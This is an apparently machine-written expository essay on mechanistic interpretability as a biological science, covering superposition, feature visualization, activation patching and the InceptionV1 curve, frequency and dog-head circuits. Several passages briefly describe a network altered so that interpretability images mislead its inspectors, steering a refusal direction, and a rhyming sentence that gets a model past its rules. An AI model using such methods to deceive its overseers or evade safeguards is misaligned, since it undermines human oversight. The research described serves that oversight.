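# Interpretability as the Biology of Neural Networks

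## What a trained network contains and how it is examined

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers record the numbers inside a trained network and try to work out the steps of its computation. Some of them model this work on biology. They describe and catalogue a network's parts, trace how those parts interact in particular cases, and expect general theory to come later.

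Neural networks suit a biological approach because nobody designs their internal workings directly. People write the procedure by which a network learns, and that procedure produces the workings. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a very long series of small sums. Its basic unit is the neuron. A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. In many networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero:

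a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 has an activation of 1 when its inputs are 1 and 0.5. When its inputs are 0 and 1, the total is −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. An input excites the neuron through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. The activations change with every new input, but the weights stay fixed after training, so whatever the network has learned must be in the weights.

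Training starts from random weights. The training algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It then repeats this with many more examples. An image classifier may have several million weights; GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Researchers who have the weights can read every one exactly, record every activation and rerun the network as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they have no description of what the weights and activations are for.

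### A vision network and a language model

Much of the early work concerns InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so weights that detect a curve in one corner detect it everywhere. Researchers usually call the neurons that share these weights a channel, or loosely a single "neuron" or "unit". The weights that link one channel to another form a small grid, five by five for example, which researchers can view as an image.

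Large language models have a different design, the transformer. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It begins by converting each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This running vector, one for each position in the text, is the residual stream. Every layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its own result back in, in two steps:

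h′ = h + Attention(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. Many attention heads work in parallel, and each head calculates how much weight to give each position in the text so far, then copies some information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step works on each position separately and contains ordinary neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", the vector at the last position initially holds little more than the word "in". Attention heads must copy information about the tower to that position before the network can give "Paris" a high score.

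Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel and points out that it must be crowded. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by about a hundred to one.

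They also showed that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match gives a network that behaves identically. This is impossible inside an MLP layer, because a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. It therefore makes much more sense to ask what one MLP neuron responds to than to ask the same of the 300th number in the residual stream.

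### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or text written in French. In the simplest case, one neuron tracks the property. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of activations that rises and falls with the property, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. The definition is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect what the network does with it. They treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

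A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the circuits programme on InceptionV1, gives the example of a neuron midway through the network that detects cars. Its weights make it activate strongly when earlier neurons detect windows in the upper part of an image patch and wheels in the lower part.

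In the next layer, the network has no comparable neuron for cars alone and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Another one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

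Olah and colleagues used the term superposition for cases where a network spreads a feature across neurons that also serve other features, and suggested that this lets the network store more features than it has neurons. The features then interfere with each other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores "dog" along the direction (1, 0) and "car" along the direction (0.6, 0.8). To read a feature back, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only "dog" is present, with activations (1, 0), reading "car" gives 0.6 instead of 0.

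| Present in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for "dog" | Reading for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Car only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic, and a picture of a dog produces a false reading of 0.6 for "car". A later neuron can remove the false reading by subtracting 0.6 and applying a ReLU. The dog picture then gives 0 for "car", though the true reading for "dog" also shrinks, from 1 to 0.4.

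With two features and two neurons, the network could have avoided this by choosing perpendicular directions, but that is impossible when features outnumber neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest such case, in which two features share a single number h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. A positive h therefore means the first is present, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both occur and cancel out. If each feature appears independently on 1 per cent of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000. The total squared error is then 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for a scheme that stores one feature perfectly and always reports the other as absent.

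So superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored extra ones in overlapping directions when the features were sparse.

The same thing may explain polysemantic neurons in large models, but this is still a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues note that a neuron can respond to two features that do not overlap. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features do not interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with spare capacity. In any of these cases, researchers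 cannot rely on single neurons as their units of analysis, and many now use added networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, to search for directions that are easier to interpret.

### Looking at what activates a unit

The simplest way to learn what a neuron or direction responds to is to run many inputs through the network and pick out those that activate it most. These dataset examples are real inputs, and they can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. But they show only correlation. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a set of dog photographs does not reveal which of the two the neuron detects. A coherent set of examples is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random combinations of neurons often seem meaningful too, though less often than single neurons do.

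The same article describes a second method, which generates an image that strongly activates the neuron. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats, keeping the network's weights fixed. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency static that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints, for example penalising fine noise or shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps.

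Everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so these images should separate the features that cause a neuron to activate from those that merely occur alongside them. They can still mislead by showing only part of what a neuron responds to. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the first synthesised image suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head. A more varied set suggested fur texture, and the dataset examples, which included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture, were broadly consistent with that.

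In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim. They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different spot, and asked which copy would activate an InceptionV1 unit more. People who had seen no examples of what activates the unit chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. Those who had first seen synthesised images that strongly activate it were correct about 67 per cent of the time, and those who had first seen strongly activating images from the dataset did equally well.

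The network itself can also make synthesised images misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately added a small circuit to InceptionV1 so that the image synthesised for a feather unit showed something else entirely, with almost no change in the network's accuracy. Ordinary networks contain no such circuit. A second finding is harder to dismiss, because the researchers also showed that unaltered networks process synthesised images along largely different paths from natural ones.

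Both methods concern what drives a unit. Neither says what the unit's activation goes on to do.

### Reading weights

A network's weights are its mechanism, so researchers can read connections directly instead of inferring them from correlations. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues examined the grid of weights linking an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one for the same orientation. The strong positive weights lay along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Early detectors for the opposite orientation had negative weights instead. The later neuron therefore activates strongly when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen if a weight changes.

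This worked because the researchers already had a good idea of what the neurons at both ends detect. A grid of weights between two polysemantic neurons can't be read the same way. In a transformer, any earlier layer can also affect a later one through the residual stream, and the strength of each attention link depends on the text. The weights show which influences are possible, but researchers have to run the network to learn which ones matter for a given input. Even in the curve circuit, many smaller weights remained unexplained.

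### Intervening on activations

Researchers test whether an activation affects the output by changing it while the network runs. They can suppress it by setting it to zero or to its average value. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed features more strongly by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. Researchers can also add more of a feature's direction than the input produced, which is called steering, or replace the activation with one from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this replacement activation patching; it is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

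*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives a simple example. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and researchers save its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in this context. Researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers and positions to map where the information is located.

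A successful swap shows that an activation is sufficient, but an activation can be sufficient without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) traces this to redundancy. Suppose three attention heads each carry enough information about the city to determine the answer on their own. Swapping any one of them turns "Rome" into "Paris", yet deleting any one changes nothing, because the other two remain. A researcher who ran only the deletions would wrongly conclude that none of the heads matters.

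Interventions can also create the effect they appear to uncover. A changed activation may take a value that never occurs on real inputs, and the rest of the network may then behave abnormally. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the known cases. In one, a swap succeeds by activating a parallel pathway that is inactive in normal use, though researchers disagree about how common this is. In another, later layers compensate for a deletion, so the deleted part looks less important than it was. Agreement between several kinds of intervention, on many inputs, is much better evidence than a single swap, but it may still identify only one of several mechanisms. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which reliably makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing them, need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

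## The claim that networks should be studied like organisms

Recording what a unit responds to, switching it off and watching what changes are ordinary procedures in physiology and neuroscience. Some interpretability researchers think the resemblance goes beyond technique. Their view combines three claims:

- About the object: training, like evolution, is a simple process that yields intricate mechanisms nobody designed.
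- About method: researchers should therefore observe, dissect, intervene on and describe networks, as biologists do with organisms.
- About timing: description has to come first, and general theory later.

The claim about timing rests on the history of biology. It could be false even if networks are as intricate as organisms and biological methods suit them.

### Who holds the view

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on the circuits of InceptionV1, made the comparison in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note on his website. He wrote that analogies with physics encourage researchers to zoom out, while analogies with biology encourage them to look closely at details. He described trained networks as something like a newly discovered alien organism, and compared the researchers who study their insides to early anatomists, who found rich structure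 before they had principles to organise it. He likened distinctive patterns of weights in the later layers to tissues, and components that specialise in one task to brain regions. He had once thought the link with neuroscience was superficial, but in his own work he kept finding things that neuroscientists had already found in brains. He called the analogies speculative and advised taking them with "a big grain of salt".

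The alien comparison also appears in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, where Olah used it to explain why interpretability matters. He said that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what these systems do, everybody would be falling over themselves to find out how.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a major 2025 study, makes the comparison in its title. Lindsey and colleagues write that the principles of evolution are straightforward but the mechanisms it produces are "spectacularly intricate". They think simple training algorithms likewise produce intricate mechanisms inside language models, and they compare their tools for studying them to a microscope.

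Lindsey's co-author Joshua Batson told a Stanford class a few weeks later that interpretability is to trained networks what biology is to evolved life. He said models are "grown, not built", with the architecture as a scaffold, the data as nutrients, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as the sun the network grows towards. In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, he described models as "almost like biological systems" and compared them with a trained horse, which may stop for reasons its rider can't work out.

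Emmanuel Ameisen, who co-wrote the study, says in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability* that few people would analyse a program by turning parts of it off to see what it stops doing, but that one would do this to understand how a mouse works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Olah with the idea that AI systems are grown more than built, and compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony.

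In January 2026, Will Douglas Heaven profiled researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere who study language models like organisms, in MIT Technology Review. In *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, a summary of that article, Jeffrey writes that they observe behaviour, trace internal signals and map functional regions without assuming a tidy underlying logic. Jeffrey attributes much of the difficulty of understanding these models to their size, since a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Tiny trained networks are opaque too, however, so size makes the problem worse but isn't its root cause.

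Most of these statements come from one company and from people who work together, so they provide little independent support for one another. But the approach has spread more widely. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a 2025 essay that argues for a different approach, calls the biological one mainstream and says it is used at Google DeepMind and the interpretability organisations Goodfire and Transluce, as well as at Anthropic.

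### "Grown, not built"

None of these researchers sets the view out as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People choose how to train a network, and training then produces mechanisms that nobody chose.
2. These mechanisms are intricate, and nobody can work them out from the training procedure alone.
3. Anyone who wants to understand them therefore has to examine the finished network.
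4. Biology has the right methods for doing so.

The slogan "grown, not built" overstates the first step. In a footnote, Amodei notes that people do control the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He compares these with a plant's species, its water and sunlight, and its trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

Some design choices determine much more of a network's structure than a trellis determines of a plant's. For instance, engineers made convolutional networks reuse the same weights across the whole image. Olah's note contrasts this with biology, where repeated body segments and bilateral symmetry had to evolve. He adds that transformers are a closer match to organisms because their designers fix less in advance.

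In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, he found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He presents his wider conclusions as a working hypothesis. If he is right, much of what made the original network hard to interpret was a side effect of engineering decisions rather than something training always produces.

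But the engineers who made those improvements wanted deep layers to learn better, and the legible neurons were an accident. Design choices can transform a network's mechanisms without anyone intending the result, and that is enough for the argument. A bred animal is perhaps a better comparison than a plant on a trellis, because breeders select for traits like speed or milk yield without knowing which changes in the body will produce them.

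Developers can change a model without fully understanding it, which also makes it hard to repair. A programmer can rewrite a faulty line of code, but when researchers find a faulty mechanism in a model, Ameisen says, developers still have to look for training examples that will teach it a better one. He likens this to helping a child by changing the school curriculum. Direct edits are possible but crude. When Anthropic amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Amodei recalls, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

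### From intricate mechanisms to descriptive study

Simple selection can produce intricate results that nobody could infer from the selection rule. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a toy model in which a computer randomly mutates a simple pattern-generating rule and selects for rules whose patterns last longer. Almost every sequence of mutations led to longer-lasting patterns. Some produced elaborate patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps, and different sequences often achieved long lifetimes through different mechanisms. Someone who knew only that the procedure favoured long-lived patterns could not say which mechanism a particular run had produced.

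Batson knew how Anthropic trains its language model Claude, but he still guessed wrong about how it writes a rhyming couplet. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had expected Claude to pick the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, but the experiments showed that candidate words were already active before that line began.

Intricate things are not always describable, however. A cryptographic hash function scrambles data by a short, fixed recipe, and dissecting it would teach us little because its designers took care to leave no large-scale structure. There is some reason to expect trained networks to be more describable, because they learn from a world full of repeated structure. Cars have wheels and windows, for example, and a network can use this to recognise them. But researchers can establish that networks contain describable parts only by finding them.

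Some intricate things can be explained without describing every part. Amodei lists snowflakes among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, and nobody explains their sixfold symmetry by cataloguing branches. *Interpretability through two lenses* argues for this approach, which is the physicist's. Thermodynamics describes a gas by a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, without following its molecules, and equally simple laws may hold for networks. The essay cites a finding that many different networks follow similar paths through training. It also argues that the biological approach adds to the mess, because researchers train extra networks to find features, and these produce millions of features that somebody must then interpret. A commenter replied that the mess may be what researchers need to study, because if one rhyming sentence can get a model to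 break its rules, a single quantity averaged over millions of weights will miss the cause.

Developers can test and improve a product without either kind of understanding, so an engineer may doubt that either is needed. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, and developers largely fixed this without working out the cause. Batson, who gave the Stanford class this example, found it worrying. He argued that as models improve, the odd behaviour becomes subtler and may persist in difficult cases where people can no longer check the answer.

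The case for description is therefore strongest when researchers want to know why a model gave a particular answer, or whether it would answer a new kind of question in the same way. Tests can show how often a model fails, and large-scale laws may predict how its error rate falls as it grows, but neither explains these things. Batson concedes that "it's just math" accurately describes what a model does, but finds it unsatisfying because nobody can use it to reason about what the model will do next. On the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he compared a useful explanation to the discovery of aspirin. People can chew willow bark for a headache without knowing why it works, but chemists who have identified the active compound can make it without the tree and develop related drugs.

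A well-known experiment gives grounds to doubt that biology's methods are the right ones. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the neuroscientist's toolkit to a full simulation of a simple microprocessor. They measured what single transistors responded to, disabled transistors one at a time, and looked for correlations between transistor states and the chip's behaviour. They found plenty of structure, including transistors whose loss stopped one video game but not others, yet the results did not reveal how the processor is organised. The chip was as fully readable as a network is, so complete access does not make up for a weak method, and the effect of disabling a part is weak evidence about what the part does. Interpretability researchers can do more than this toolkit allowed, for example by swapping activations between two runs or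 tracing which features feed into which others. But they have no designer's blueprint to check their answers against, whereas Jonas and Kording did.

### How networks differ from organisms

Dissection and intervention work better on networks than on animals because networks differ from animals in ways that help researchers. Researchers have access to all the weights, which Olah's note singles out as an advantage over neuroscience. They can also copy the network exactly, delete a different part from each copy, and attribute any change in the output to the deletion, whereas two mice differ before the experiment starts. Repeating a run with the same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

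Exact copies, however, don't help researchers separate general traits from the quirks of one network. Biologists make this distinction by examining many individuals of a species, but a thousand copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku all have the same quirks. Researchers need to train another network for comparison, which is very expensive for a large model.

The most familiar objection to the analogy, that networks are nothing like brains, is weaker than it seems. Real nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", the science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). The article also notes that artificial networks lack the brain's diversity of neurons. These differences are a reason not to assume that a finding about brains will hold for networks, but they don't count against studying a network as an unfamiliar organism with its own anatomy,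 which is what Olah's talk of aliens suggests.

A more serious difference, which If Anyone Builds It's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out, is that natural selection has to build an entire brain from a small genome, while gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts every weight directly. A small genome favours simple solutions, and probably also reuse. Olah suggests that segments and symmetry let DNA encode complex bodies compactly. An anatomist who understands one vertebra can use that knowledge to understand the others. Training puts much less pressure of this kind on a network, except where engineers force it to use the same weights in many places, so researchers have less reason to assume that one part resembles another.

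It is also unclear what a network's parts are. Lindsey and colleagues propose that features are the basic units of a model's computation, as cells are of living things, but warn in a footnote that the comparison "shouldn't be taken too literally". Cells are well defined, and biologists no longer dispute whether they are the basic units, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve. The features in their study belong to a separately trained substitute for parts of the model, so the features they find depend partly on how they built the substitute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, study the network's own neurons instead and report that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

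Olah's note uses the analogy even more loosely. It compares the network to an organism, a brain, a set of interacting genes and an ecosystem, and it compares the weights to DNA in one place and a body in another. These comparisons are fine for suggesting experiments, but they would be a poor basis for predicting the results, because each would lead to a different prediction.

Finally, networks do not reproduce, which affects what "function" can mean. On one influential account in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts survive and leave offspring. A curve detector has no ancestors, but it does have a training history, in which the algorithm adjusted its weights because the changes reduced error. Researchers can save the network at every stage of training, which gives them a more complete record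 of its development than fossils give of evolution. Olah suggests, with low confidence, that neurons compete during training. Many begin to detect similar things, one does it best, and the others shift to different tasks.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from a similar picture, in which circuits are the units that training selects, but came to think that it assumes we can already tell where a circuit begins and ends. There is no agreed way to do that, and without one we can't say that training favoured a particular circuit. For now, it is safer to use "function" to mean what a part contributes to the network's output, which interventions can test. A biologist can call a heart defective if it fails to pump, but this use of "function" provides no such standard for a neuron. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and cars, an intervention can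 show what each response contributes, but not which one the neuron is supposed to have.

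## Describing one vision network neuron by neuron

The first sustained attempt to study a network in this way was the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles about InceptionV1 that the online journal Distill published in 2020 and 2021. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, counting each channel once. That is too many for one person to examine closely, but the organisers thought a group could study each neuron and its connections in turn. They invited short papers on single circuits or small families of neurons, which were unusually narrow topics for machine learning.

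Olah and colleagues opened the series in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. They asked what researchers would find if they spent "thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections". This work would be worth doing only if two claims held. The first was that features are the fundamental units of a network, that they correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that people can usually understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. A third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, would make the work more useful but was not essential. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and intended them partly as advice about how to look at networks.

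Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some had argued that image classifiers respond mainly to texture, or to patterns that people can't see, and that neurons which seem to detect objects merely correlate with them. The team chose curve detectors as a test case. Nearly everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and curve detectors are only a modest step beyond those. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the input for researchers to follow every connection back to the pixels.

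### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The curve detectors are ten neurons in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. InceptionV1 learned these detectors even though it was trained only to name what was in a photograph.

It is fairly easy to show that a strong activation in one of these neurons correlates with a curve in the image. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) also aims to show that curves cause the activation, that many kinds of curve do so, and that the neurons have no important second role. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments, four of which rely on showing images to the neurons and three on the neurons' weights.

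The team synthesised images that activate each neuron as strongly as possible. These images always contained curves, even when the team adjusted the procedure to produce more varied ones. This is good evidence that curves activate the neurons, but it is little help in explaining weaker activations. The evidence also looks less decisive now that Geirhos and colleagues have found that networks process synthesised images along largely different paths from natural ones.

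The team therefore also looked at photographs from the training set. For one neuron, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated it. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels matched the activations well, and the neuron was highly selective when strongly active. But it was active in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers extrapolated from the labels to the whole dataset, most of the curves seemed to be in images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all.

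They responded that strong activations affect the rest of the network more than weak ones, so they weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency. On this measure, an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as one of 5 that occurs once in ten. With this weighting, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total output.

The team attributed the large remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. They visualised which neurons in the previous layer had driven the activation, and found subtle curves in many of the images labelled as having none. This explanation is plausible, but the team used the network's own earlier neurons to correct labels that Cammarata had made to test the network.

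Artificial drawings avoid the labelling problem, because the researchers know what is in them. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight edges at the right angle produced a partial response. So did two straight lines meeting at a corner, and that response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into a curve. Barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could also move the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the description "curve detector" gives no reason to expect.

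Finally, the team took photographs that strongly activated one detector and rotated them. As that detector's activation fell, the next one's rose, so the ten neurons seem to detect rotated versions of the same curve. Together they cover roughly the full circle of orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons partly fill these gaps by responding to curves in two orientations.

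### How the weights detect a curve

The remaining three arguments concern how the network computes and uses the curve detectors' activations. The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. The large positive weights on these inputs lie along a curve.

A simplified example shows why this arrangement works. Suppose the five-by-five grid of weights from an early curve detector to a later one has 1s at five positions that form an arch, with three in the middle of the top row and one at each end of the second row. The three positions under the arch, in the middle of the second row, have weights of −0.5, and the rest are zero. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of the five arch positions, it adds 5 to the later neuron's total. If those five activations are in a straight line along the second row instead, it adds only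 0.5, because the two positive weights add 2 and the three negative ones subtract 1.5.

Olah and colleagues describe the later neuron as detecting tangent curves, small curves that run in roughly the same direction as the large curve at each point. An early detector with a slightly different orientation has stronger weights on the side of the large curve it matches better.

The weights of the other curve detectors contain the same pattern, rotated, so a researcher who understands one detector can largely understand the rest. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), a separate article in the thread, describes such symmetries. The published grids are slightly simplified. InceptionV1 computes this connection in two steps with a ReLU between them, but the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU.

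Curve detection also changes from layer to layer. Cammarata and colleagues found curve neurons in four successive layers. Those in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in the fifth do not. By the sixth layer, the neurons that respond to curves seem to detect particular objects. Photographs showed that one was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. It had looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other orientations. The researchers admit that deciding when a curve neuron counts as an object detector is a matter of judgement.

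Later neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors and combine it in sensible arrangements. This is useful evidence that the curve detectors respond to curves, because it does not depend on which images researchers choose to show the network. If the curve detectors responded to something else, it would be odd for circle detectors to rely on them.

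The most demanding test was to build the circuit from scratch. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors, without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on drawn curves, these artificial neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

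Rebuilding the circuit is a stricter test than labeling a neuron a "curve detector", because a program written from a mistaken account of the mechanism would probably fail to detect curves. The rebuilt circuit therefore shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to detect curves. The original neurons may also do other things, since many of their smaller weights remain unexplained. Agreement on clean drawings is also an easier test than agreement on photographs.

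Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. At that pace, nobody could finish 10,000 neurons. They argued that a quick look is usually enough to learn a family's main function, and that they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance. But only the detailed work established that this first impression was right, and most neurons in the network never got that check.

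### An unexpected family

High-low frequency detectors are a better test than curve detectors of whether the method can uncover something new, because researchers may have found curve detectors only because they were looking for them. While going through the fourth layer, mixed3a, the team came across fifteen neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine, rapidly changing detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth (low frequency). A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background.

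Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, tested the family in much the same way. They synthesised images, looked at photographs, and drew patterns that varied in orientation and in the difference in frequency between the two sides. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full circle. They also responded to a music player's brushed metal case next to its shiny screen, so they were not simply detecting the edges of objects.

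The researchers then examined the weights to find out where the orientation comes from. It appears to come from how the fourth-layer neurons arrange their inputs in space, rather than from earlier neurons that already detect a change of texture in a particular direction. The strongest inputs to every detector fell into the same two groups, one that detects fine textures and one that detects coarse textures, both regardless of direction. Fine-texture neurons excite the detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, and coarse-texture neurons do the reverse. Swapping the sides or rotating the arrangement gives the other members of the family.

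To check that the two groups were real, the team used a standard technique that breaks a table of weights into a few simpler parts. It recovered the same two groups. When shown plain textures, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and orientation had little effect on either. One exception is an earlier neuron that already detects contrasts between textures, but its weights suggest that the detectors mostly use it as another sign of fine detail.

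The network appears to use these neurons to find the boundaries of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries. These eight respond in mostly the same way whichever side is sharp, which makes sense because the object could be on either side.

The family surprised OpenAI's Circuits team, though it was not entirely new. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already tested AlexNet, an earlier vision network, for sensitivity to blur and found units that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. The Circuits team found the same sort of neuron by going through a layer without knowing what was there, which is good evidence that describing neurons systematically can reveal things nobody was looking for.

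### Dog heads and cars

Deeper in the network, neurons respond to whole objects. Researchers can't generate test images of objects as easily as they can draw curves, but they can still read the weights. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. Over a hundred of InceptionV1's categories are dog breeds, so it has many neurons for dogs.

The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each stage, neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other, which sharpens the difference between the two. One pair of neurons detects a head joined to a neck, and the weights show that each responds only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. The pathways converge on neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Their weights are offset in different directions for left-facing and right-facing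 heads, so that the snouts line up at the same point.

Training could have produced something much cruder, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The network also has more direct routes from these parts to the later head detectors, but the two pathways do affect the output. Olah reported in his talk that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Someone who had read only the weights would have predicted this error.

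The car circuit also starts with a clean feature, a neuron in mixed4c that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across neurons that also respond to dogs. Because the network already had a separate car neuron, a failure to tell cars from dogs cannot explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues based their idea of superposition on this example. It shows that a clean feature can become mixed, but their explanation was a conjecture, and one circuit could not show how common such mixing is.

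### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

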